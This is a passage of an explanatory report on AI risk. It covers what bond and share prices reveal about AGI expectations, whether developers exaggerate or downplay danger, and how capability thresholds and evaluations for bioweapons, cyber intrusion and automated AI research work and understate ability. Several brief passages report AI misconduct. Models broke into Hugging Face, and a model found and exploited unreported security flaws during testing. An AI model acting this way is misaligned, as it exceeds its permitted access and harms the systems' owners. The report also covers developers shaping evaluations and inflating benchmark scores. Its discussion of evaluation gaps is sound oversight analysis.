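An earlier model by the same economist gives the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up well in advance. The predicted direction therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check about who owns what and why they save.

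The effect of extinction risk is less ambiguous, since it raises interest rates in all the kinds of model that Chow and colleagues review. But people may save more to prepare for a disaster that would leave survivors, which lowers rates. An AI-assisted pandemic or a series of attacks on infrastructure would probably leave survivors, so low rates are no reason to feel reassured about most of the harms that developers test for.

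### How bonds react to new models

Researchers can learn more from how interest rates change when AI news arrives than from the overall level of rates, which depends on many other things. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US bond yields, the returns investors get from holding bonds, around major model releases by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Their main analysis covered 15 dates.

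For each release, they compared yields 15 trading days before with yields up to 15 trading days after. They repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates to find out whether chance could explain the changes. Yields fell after the releases, typically by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for weeks, although by the rule above, news of faster progress should raise them. For 30-year government bonds, a result that extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For ten-year bonds the figure was 15%, too high to rule out chance.

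The movements were no larger than usual, but they tended to go in the same direction. Andrews and Farboodi had expected larger movements in differing directions, because some releases should impress investors and others disappoint them.

In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi published a new version covering 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. It leaves out DeepSeek and groups the releases by whether users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later at the time. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when the predicted date moved earlier, but not around the other 13. The result for the 17 was strong over 15 trading days either side of a release, but over 30 days it was weaker and failed one of the two main statistical tests.

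Under the simplest economic model, the falls imply that investors had lowered their expectations of growth or of extreme outcomes. The average release lowered investors' implied estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.208 percentage points in the 2025 version and by 0.098 in the 2026 version. Both figures look too large. In either version, the total fall over all the releases is about three percentage points, so investors would have needed a starting estimate of at least 3% a year, which is hard to reconcile with the low real rates of 2022.

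Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other readings:

- **Unequal gains:** AI may enrich shareholders while leaving the buyers of safe bonds worse off, as in Maresca's 2026 model.
- **More saving:** AI may increase the wealth of people who already save a large share of their income, some of which goes into bonds.
- **Safer government debt:** Faster growth would bring in more tax and make default less likely. However, the price of insurance against a US default did not change in the way this explanation would suggest.
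- **Other news:** Something else may have moved yields at the same time. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4, for instance, though dropping any one date did not change the overall pattern.

Andrews and Farboodi describe a related study by Daniel Björkegren that complicates all of these explanations. It found that yields fell around releases of models with private weights but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

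PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI may hold real rates down over the medium term even if it eventually raises growth. If so, rates could be low even when investors expect a great deal from AI. The bond evidence suggests that investors pay attention to new models, but it cannot show whether they expect AGI soon.

### Why share prices are ambiguous

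Rising shares in AI companies might seem a more direct forecast. But a share is a claim on future profits, and AI can affect both the size of those profits and how much investors value them today. If dividends grow steadily, a simple formula gives the price:

price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 ÷ (discount rate − dividend growth)

The discount rate is the return that investors demand. It includes the real interest rate, so it tends to rise when real rates do. The table is based on a starting discount rate of 7%, starting dividend growth of 2%, and the assumption that AI adds two percentage points to growth across the economy.

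| Scenario | Discount rate | Dividend growth | Price ÷ dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 7% | 2% | 20 |
| Faster growth, σ = 2 | 8% | 4% | 25 |
| Faster growth, σ = 1 | 9% | 4% | 20 |
| Faster growth, σ = 0.5 | 11% | 4% | 14 |
| Yearly extinction risk of 1%, no faster growth | 8% | 2% | 17 |

Good news about growth can therefore raise share prices, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. Economists usually put σ, which measures this willingness, between 0.2 and 2, according to Chow and colleagues, and that range includes all three results. Extinction risk lowers share prices, so a rise could even mean that investors had become less worried about catastrophe.

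A single company's share price also depends on how much of the profit from AI it keeps. A chipmaker can prosper while competition erodes developers' profits, and a developer can build a remarkable model and then lose its customers to a cheaper one. People may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, which would raise prices even if expected profits stayed the same.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction to AI model releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate that, after 2030, there is about a 4% chance each year of another productivity jump. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it depends on the rest of their model being right.

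### What a crash would show

A crash in AI investment would be evidence against AGI being near only to the extent that disappointing technology caused the crash. The expert-systems boom ended partly because the programs were costly to maintain and handled unfamiliar problems badly. In the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, by contrast, many companies went bankrupt because they had built more network capacity than they could sell, and internet use kept growing afterwards.

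An AI crash could likewise begin with too many data centres, rising interest rates or a large borrower that could not repay its debts. None of these would be much evidence of what the next model could do.

Rapid technical progress could even cause a crash. If cheap or downloadable models matched the best commercial ones, developers might have to cut prices too far to pay for their data centres. Investors would lose heavily just as powerful capabilities became available to many more people, which would increase the risk of misuse.

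The order of events would help identify what caused the crash. If new models had stopped improving before it, despite larger training budgets, there would be good reason to expect AGI to arrive later. If models were still improving quickly while sales fell short, the crash would mainly show that investors had overestimated how soon they could make money. Tests run after the crash would be harder to interpret, because the loss of funding would itself slow progress.

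If the boom ends, anyone who treats it as evidence that AGI is near should become only slightly less confident, unless the technology has clearly stalled. A crash would not affect capabilities that developers have already measured. For example, Astra would still be able to find and exploit flaws in a widely used browser even if every company that invested in it went bankrupt.

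## Do companies overstate or understate the danger?

Outsiders know that Astra can break into a widely used browser because OpenAI tested the model and published the result. Most public knowledge of dangerous capabilities comes from developers in this way, and developers could gain or lose a lot of money depending on how people react. Some critics think companies exaggerate the danger because a frightening product sounds powerful, while others think companies play it down so that they can keep building and selling.

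### Why companies might exaggerate

Anyone who warns that a product could transform the world is also claiming that it is extremely powerful. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about the dangers of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The business site Quartz read it partly as a positioning statement, since Amodei runs one of the companies competing for trillions of dollars.

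The warnings continued as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was also boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, nearly the annual output of the United States.

Companies that ask for regulation may also expect it to hurt their rivals more than themselves. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but half the income of a start-up that earns $100 million. The advantage disappears if the rule exempts small developers, so the specific rules a company asks for matter more than whether it supports regulation in general. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that critics have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself).

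The French developer Mistral made a related complaint in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), saying it was a risk for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Mistral had its own interest in saying this, because it was responding to a safety ranking in which it had come last.

### Why companies might play the danger down

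Bad news about safety can delay a release, prompt regulation, drive customers away and reduce the value of employees' shares. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each of Anthropic's seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that safety decisions that hurt profits would affect the share price, which would give investors reason to pressure the company.

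Some insiders say that competition already has this effect. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years doing research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's view that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a company leader sounding less worried in public than in writing. The television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could really kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Two months later, Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential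 risks to society".

Companies may also withhold what they measure. Sarma and colleagues want developers to track how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, because they consider this the most relevant sign of a sudden jump in capability. They expect individual companies to be reluctant to share these figures, partly for fear of regulators and bad publicity.

### How one company can do both

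The two accusations can both be true, because one is about future AI and the other is about current models. A company gains by making future AI sound powerful, since investors pay today for what AI may be able to do in five years. It also gains by downplaying hazards in its current model, because they cost it money now.

A speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, fits this pattern. In October, a month before the share sale, Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the "singularity", a period when AI makes science advance too fast for people to keep up, had begun. In *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark explains that the speech dealt mainly with the benefits and that later newsletters would cover the risks. Clark also acknowledges both narrating AI's progress and helping to cause it. Clark may have emphasised the benefits because the audience was economists, but that emphasis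 would also suit a company about to sell shares.

OpenAI showed the same contrast in September, when it rated Astra below High for AI research and then announced its automated research intern.

| Statement | Main audience | Commercial motive | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of future AI | Investors and recruits | Raise the company's value | Too powerful or too soon |
| Score in mathematics or coding | Customers | Sell the model | Too high |
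| Result of a dangerous-capability test | Regulators and the public | Release on time | Too low |
| Description of safeguards | Customers and regulators | Reassure them | Too confident |
| Risk warning in a prospectus | Investors and courts | Avoid lawsuits | Too broad, with no probabilities |

Computer intrusion is a partial exception. A model that can find unknown security flaws is dangerous, but a security firm may want to buy it for that ability. By placing Astra at its Critical level, OpenAI both accepted restrictions on the model and advertised what the model can do.

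The prospectus is weaker evidence than it sounds. Shareholders who lose money can sue a company over a risk it didn't mention, so lawyers list any risk that might matter. Anthropic's warning shows that the company thought catastrophe was worth listing, but not how likely it considered catastrophe to be.

### Two inflated test scores

The best-documented cases of companies distorting evidence involve ordinary capabilities. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

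Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding earlier. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold some solutions as a check. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was a different version, the set of problems had changed and OpenAI may have let its model use more compute. But readers of the original announcement had no way to know that OpenAI had financed the test.

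When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version it offered for download. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, but LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

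Both companies made their models look more capable, as we would expect from the table, and companies have similar freedom with financial figures, as OpenAI's restated revenue showed. Neither case shows a company exaggerating a danger. The greater worry is how much a company can influence a test that it pays for or enters on its own terms. In a test for dangerous capabilities, where a low score would suit the company, it could use the same influence to lower its score.

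A more direct way to check whether companies exaggerate danger is to compare their old warnings with what happened. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years. That period has now passed, and in the laboratory AI has so far helped experts more than novices, so the warning looks early, though it had some basis.

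### The calls for a slowdown

Four days after replying to Coxon's resignation, Amodei published the essay on pacing, in which he argues that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed. By late July, more than 1,100 AI company employees had already signed a statement on pacing, nearly a quarter of them anonymously.

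Each of the four leaders had something to gain from a slowdown. Karpf argues that Anthropic was winning the race, so a slowdown for everyone might have preserved its lead. OpenAI could have used the time to catch up, and supporting restraint may have helped its reputation after its models broke into Hugging Face. Musk's company was also behind. Google can wait longer than the others because it earns most of its money from advertising.

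They also risked putting off investors, because developers need fast growth to justify their spending. Amodei was calling for slower progress two months before Anthropic asked the public to buy shares. If his call deterred any investors, the effect was small, as Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the share sale and another $26 billion privately.

The calls are weak evidence of the leaders' sincerity. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, so even a leader who badly wanted a joint slowdown might keep racing until the others agreed. A leader who wanted only good publicity would do the same. Altman, who described the rivalry to an audience in November as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", could have had either motive.

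A commitment that binds a company whatever its rivals do would be much better evidence. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Its lobbyists circulated a draft AI bill in Congress that left out the pacing proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads that work, said the ideas were so new that the company was still deciding whether and how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and considers the draft a poor starting point for negotiation. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them.

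People with less to gain have given similar warnings. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. Such people may still have reputations to protect or organisations to fund, and most cannot see unreleased models. Even so, their warnings make it hard to believe that companies invented the danger as a sales pitch.

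### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement's signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

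CAIS also charged that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, long-standing critics of AI development such as Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. They are unlikely to all share a commercial motive, though some have interests of their own. For example, Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes free models that compete with Anthropic's.

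The specific charges against Anthropic are easier to assess than its overall safety. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of its policy or read what it told investors, but whether the company is "safe" depends on the standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A company can be more careful than its rivals and still be the most dangerous if it is the furthest ahead.

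Anthropic has defended itself in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. At the stock exchange, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. These statements describe intentions but do not explain why the company gave up its earlier commitments.

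Anthropic's legal structure gives the promise some support, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Tallarita worries that founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute over whether to delay a model.

### When developers test their own models

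A developer usually chooses the tests, runs them, sets the threshold that the results are supposed to meet, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. This can produce a misleading answer even if everyone involved is honest.

Suppose a thorough test would give a model a score of 60, and the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more. The testers make five reasonable choices about prompts, tools, time limits and scoring, and each choice lowers the score by 5%. The model then scores 60 × 0.95⁵, or about 46, and the company releases it without the safeguards. Testers who wanted a high score could have made all five choices the other way.

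Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that governments should use companies' expertise but have someone else check their safety claims. They call this approach "trust but verify" and support it with examples from the history of consumer products and energy. Tobacco companies disputed the link between smoking and cancer for decades after their own scientists had accepted it. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s onwards, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public.

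Unlike those companies, AI developers often announce the danger themselves. The comparison is still useful because companies in both industries had better information than they gave the public. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also recommend protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because some details have to stay confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception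 only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two.

Auditors can have conflicts of interest too, especially if the company chooses and pays them. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested this in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

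Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protections, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system, so the paper's proposals deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's.

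### What outside assessors can do

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently started letting some outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

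OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The OpenAI arrangement brings in a wider range of specialists, but all four could miss a problem that falls outside their agreed scopes. METR's broader access at Anthropic makes this less likely, although six people cannot examine everything in a company of 5,300.

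Much depends on what each company redacts, because removing a recipe for an attack protects the public but removing a test score mainly protects the company. Publishing an assessment late could matter just as much. OpenAI released Astra two days after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level, so even a short delay could keep an assessment from the public until customers were already using the model.

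Neither arrangement is as independent as bank supervision. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot send them away. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and an assessor that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Financial ties can also make an assessor less independent. For instance, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire, a commercial company, in 2025.

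So far METR does not seem to have become timid. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's questions about the methods behind Anthropic's risk reporting. A harder test will come if an assessor finds a serious problem shortly before an important release.

### How much to discount a company's claim

As with investment, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the company would be to do the same thing if the claim were false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about an AI model has a 30% chance of being true, and then the company makes that claim. The percentages below are invented to show how much the company's motive can matter.

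| The company's motive | Chance it makes the claim if true | Chance it makes the claim if false | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would make the claim regardless | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| The claim helps it, but lying is risky | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| The claim hurts it | 40% | 5% | 77% |

If a company would make a claim whether or not it was true, the reader should ignore the announcement and keep the original estimate of 30%, not lower it, because a motive to exaggerate is not evidence that the danger is small. Samrat X and Sharma make this point about the slowdown calls, arguing that the leaders of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still be able to kill everyone.

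When several companies make the same claim, their agreement is weak evidence if they share the same motive, so four leaders calling for a slowdown should not count as four independent sources. Agreement between Coxon, Hinton and Amodei is more informative because their interests differ, though they may all rely on the same published results.

Forecasts that AI will become enormously powerful deserve much less weight when they come from someone selling shares, and so do assurances that a current model is safe when they come from the company waiting to release it. An admission that hurts the company deserves more weight, unless it also advertises the product. A measured result deserves the most weight when outsiders have seen the method and repeated the test, because its credibility no longer depends on the company's motives.

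## Can tests show how far a model is from a dangerous threshold?

Test results, even independently replicated ones, show how close a model is to a dangerous threshold only if people agree on where that threshold is. AI companies only partly agree on this. They also have to test what they can measure, which is usually narrower than the danger they are worried about.

### Where companies draw the line

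Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological weapons and for automated AI research. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording of all three. With Anthropic's later revisions, the thresholds come to roughly this:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
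| Biology, higher | A substitute for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the full engineering cycle without people | None |
| AI research | A substitute for all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

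All three lower biological thresholds concern people with modest skills or resources, but Google DeepMind's adds a condition about expected harm. A model that can help a novice could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but stay below Google DeepMind's if few novices are likely to try.

The companies also measure from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, for its higher threshold, compares it with a hypothetical world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed starting points matter because each new model may add only a little to the last one, so a company that compared every model with its predecessor might never find a large increase.

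Anthropic's higher biological threshold has changed most. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams develop weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that many existing models already met this threshold if it was read literally. It thought the literal reading missed the real risk, and revised the threshold in May.

Under the current version of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. The weapon now has to be only about as destructive as COVID-19, but the model has to contribute much more than before. The new threshold is clearer, but it is also further away for models that had arguably reached the old one. Anthropic's judgements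 from before and after May therefore measure distance to different thresholds.

### A common threshold for AI research

Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI research thresholds specify very different speeds but can represent the same total gain. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one year, a gain of 12 months. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the normal pace. At that pace, a company would make 15 months of normal progress in three months, which is also a gain of 12 months.

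Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year over roughly a year in 2024 and early 2025. Progress was 2.7 times as fast, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

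Anthropic's models seem closer to the threshold when the same figures are expressed as extra progress. They gained 16 points in those 134 days, compared with the 6 they would have gained at the old rate. The extra 10 points are about 60% of a year's gain at that rate, and both companies' thresholds amount to a full extra year of progress.

This measure has two weaknesses. It can't separate the contribution of AI researchers from that of extra compute, although faster progress might call for more caution whatever the cause. It also lags, because all the progress that produced a model happened before that model could help with research. A company may therefore have already crossed the threshold by the time the measure shows it.

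### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

For weapons and computer intrusion, Anterola and colleagues start from the harm a model would be expected to add in a year. The method has five steps:

1. List the ways people could use a model to do harm, such as stealing passwords or breaking into a company's network.
2. Estimate the yearly harm from each one without AI, by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success.
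3. Repeat the estimate with AI, and subtract the harm that would have happened anyway.
4. Add up the results and adjust them for how easily people can get the model.
5. Compare the total with a limit on acceptable harm.

Password theft shows how the second step works. With 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 lost per successful attempt, the yearly harm without AI is $80 billion. The total for all cybercrime is about $500 billion.

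The calculation suggests that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through a public service. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. To stay below that figure, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015).

Most of the inputs are guesses. The $500 billion comes from published research, though its 90% range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the UK's AISI measured how well models perform in a simulated attack. But Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts and the success rates for each crime to match the total. They had no source for how much each kind of access control reduces harm, and they assumed that AI gives defenders no help. The $1 billion limit also fits the model poorly, because the law applies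 it to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

Even so, the finding about public access would hold despite large errors, because the estimate is 68 times the limit. If better defences cancelled all the extra phishing, fraud and common malware, $18 billion would remain. The 1.5% figure is much more sensitive to errors, and no company should treat it as a target it could meet with confidence.

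The proposed trigger for computer intrusion applies when a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, and does not use the dollar estimates. No model had completed all the steps before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Under a common rule with this trigger, both models would have needed stronger safeguards in April. In practice, only OpenAI's policy had a threshold that applied, because Anthropic's had none for computer intrusion.

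The method does not produce a threshold in biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them or succeed, so experts have to estimate the chances of attacks that have never happened. More research could make those estimates more careful, but there would still be no record to check them against.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

Passing a test shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers bringing it out. A model that fails may succeed if testers let it work through more tokens (pieces of words). In the 32-step exercise, models got up to 59% further when testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

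A test can also understate a model's ability because it is too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known security flaws into working attacks, and a perfect score doesn't show how much harder the problems could get before the model failed. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have learned the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Models have also reached the top of the scale on written questions about planning a biological attack, so those questions no longer distinguish between models.

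A test result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Someone may write better software for connecting the model to other tools, or find a better way to split a long job among several copies. If the weights are public, people can train the model further and remove its safeguards. A company that releases weights is in effect relying on its test to cover anything people later do with them.

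For all these reasons, test scores tend to understate what a model can do. They can still overstate the danger, because a test usually leaves out some of the steps between an ability and a disaster. Suppose a biological attack has one planning stage, with a 50% chance of success, and three practical stages that each have a 10% chance. The chance of completing all four is:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

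An AI system that made the planning perfect would only double the overall chance of success, to 1 in 1,000. A system that didn't improve planning but raised the chance of success at each practical stage to 20% would multiply the overall chance by eight, to 1 in 250. Yet most biological tests measure planning, knowledge and troubleshooting, and Anterola and colleagues found no established test for the last practical stages.

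This arithmetic is reassuring only while the practical stages stay hard. If there are two independent ways through a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of getting through rises to 19%. AI systems can already design gene-editing experiments, and some work with smart glasses and robots to help people while they work in the laboratory. Nobody has shown that such systems can take a novice through a whole attack, but they are designed to help with the practical stages, whose difficulty has protected us so far.

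### What zero successes can show

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be anything up to 14%. For other numbers of attempts:

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
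| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a model fails every attempt in a large test, dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence. The remaining risk can be greater than it looks, because an attacker may try many times. With a success rate of 3%, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in computer intrusion, where another attempt may take only a little compute. In biology, each attempt can take months and use up scarce materials.

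These limits apply only to the method the testers tried. A hundred failures with one set of tools give no statistical guarantee about a different set, and if the same bad instruction caused them all, they provide little more evidence than a single failure. To rule out an ability, testers need to make many attempts with a variety of methods.

Small numbers of attempts also make successes hard to compare. GPT-5.5's 2 completions out of 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and Mythos Preview's 6 out of 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the results are only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better at this exercise.

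Anterola and colleagues' rule lets a single lucky run decide whether a model has crossed their threshold, which is what they wanted to prevent. The rule requires the bottom of the range to be above zero, and with the statistical method they chose, one success is enough to put it there. That may be acceptable, since a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by accident. But running more trials would not make the rule any stricter, because it would only give the model more chances to trigger it.

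### Looking for easier abilities first

Testers would like a warning before a model succeeds at a dangerous task. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how testers track danger as AI improves. In their simulations, testers may underestimate the danger or notice too late that a model has crossed a threshold. Both problems get worse when capabilities grow unpredictably and when developers are competing.

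Testing for easier abilities that a dangerous one depends on could give more warning. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart doubted that this was reliable, because it assumes that testers know which abilities must come first and can draw out the model's best performance on them. They thought that developers could not yet justify many such assumptions. They wanted regulators to make developers state and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence was inadequate.

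Experience since then has been mixed. In the 32-step network exercise, the easier ability was completing some of the steps, and it did provide a warning. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026, though neither ever finished. In April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, and both sometimes finished. Someone tracking only full completions would have seen no progress until April. But the average could not be used to predict how often a model would finish, since the two models that averaged 22 steps had 2 and 6 completions.

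In biology, tests gave an early warning that was hard to use. Experts score about 22% on a test of practical virology problems. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored around 30%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 52% in 2026. Results from Anthropic's trials of how much AI helps people write a full laboratory plan did not rise at the same pace. People working with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the twofold increase that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic's testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

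Anthropic's trials were small, so the apparent rise and fall may be chance. Still, models had been outscoring experts on the virology test for some time without a clear jump in how much they helped people with the whole task. Either the test measures something that attackers don't much need, or the other obstacles are still holding them back.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about those other obstacles is the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which Hong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. Hong and colleagues registered their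 plan beforehand, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core of the procedure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others.

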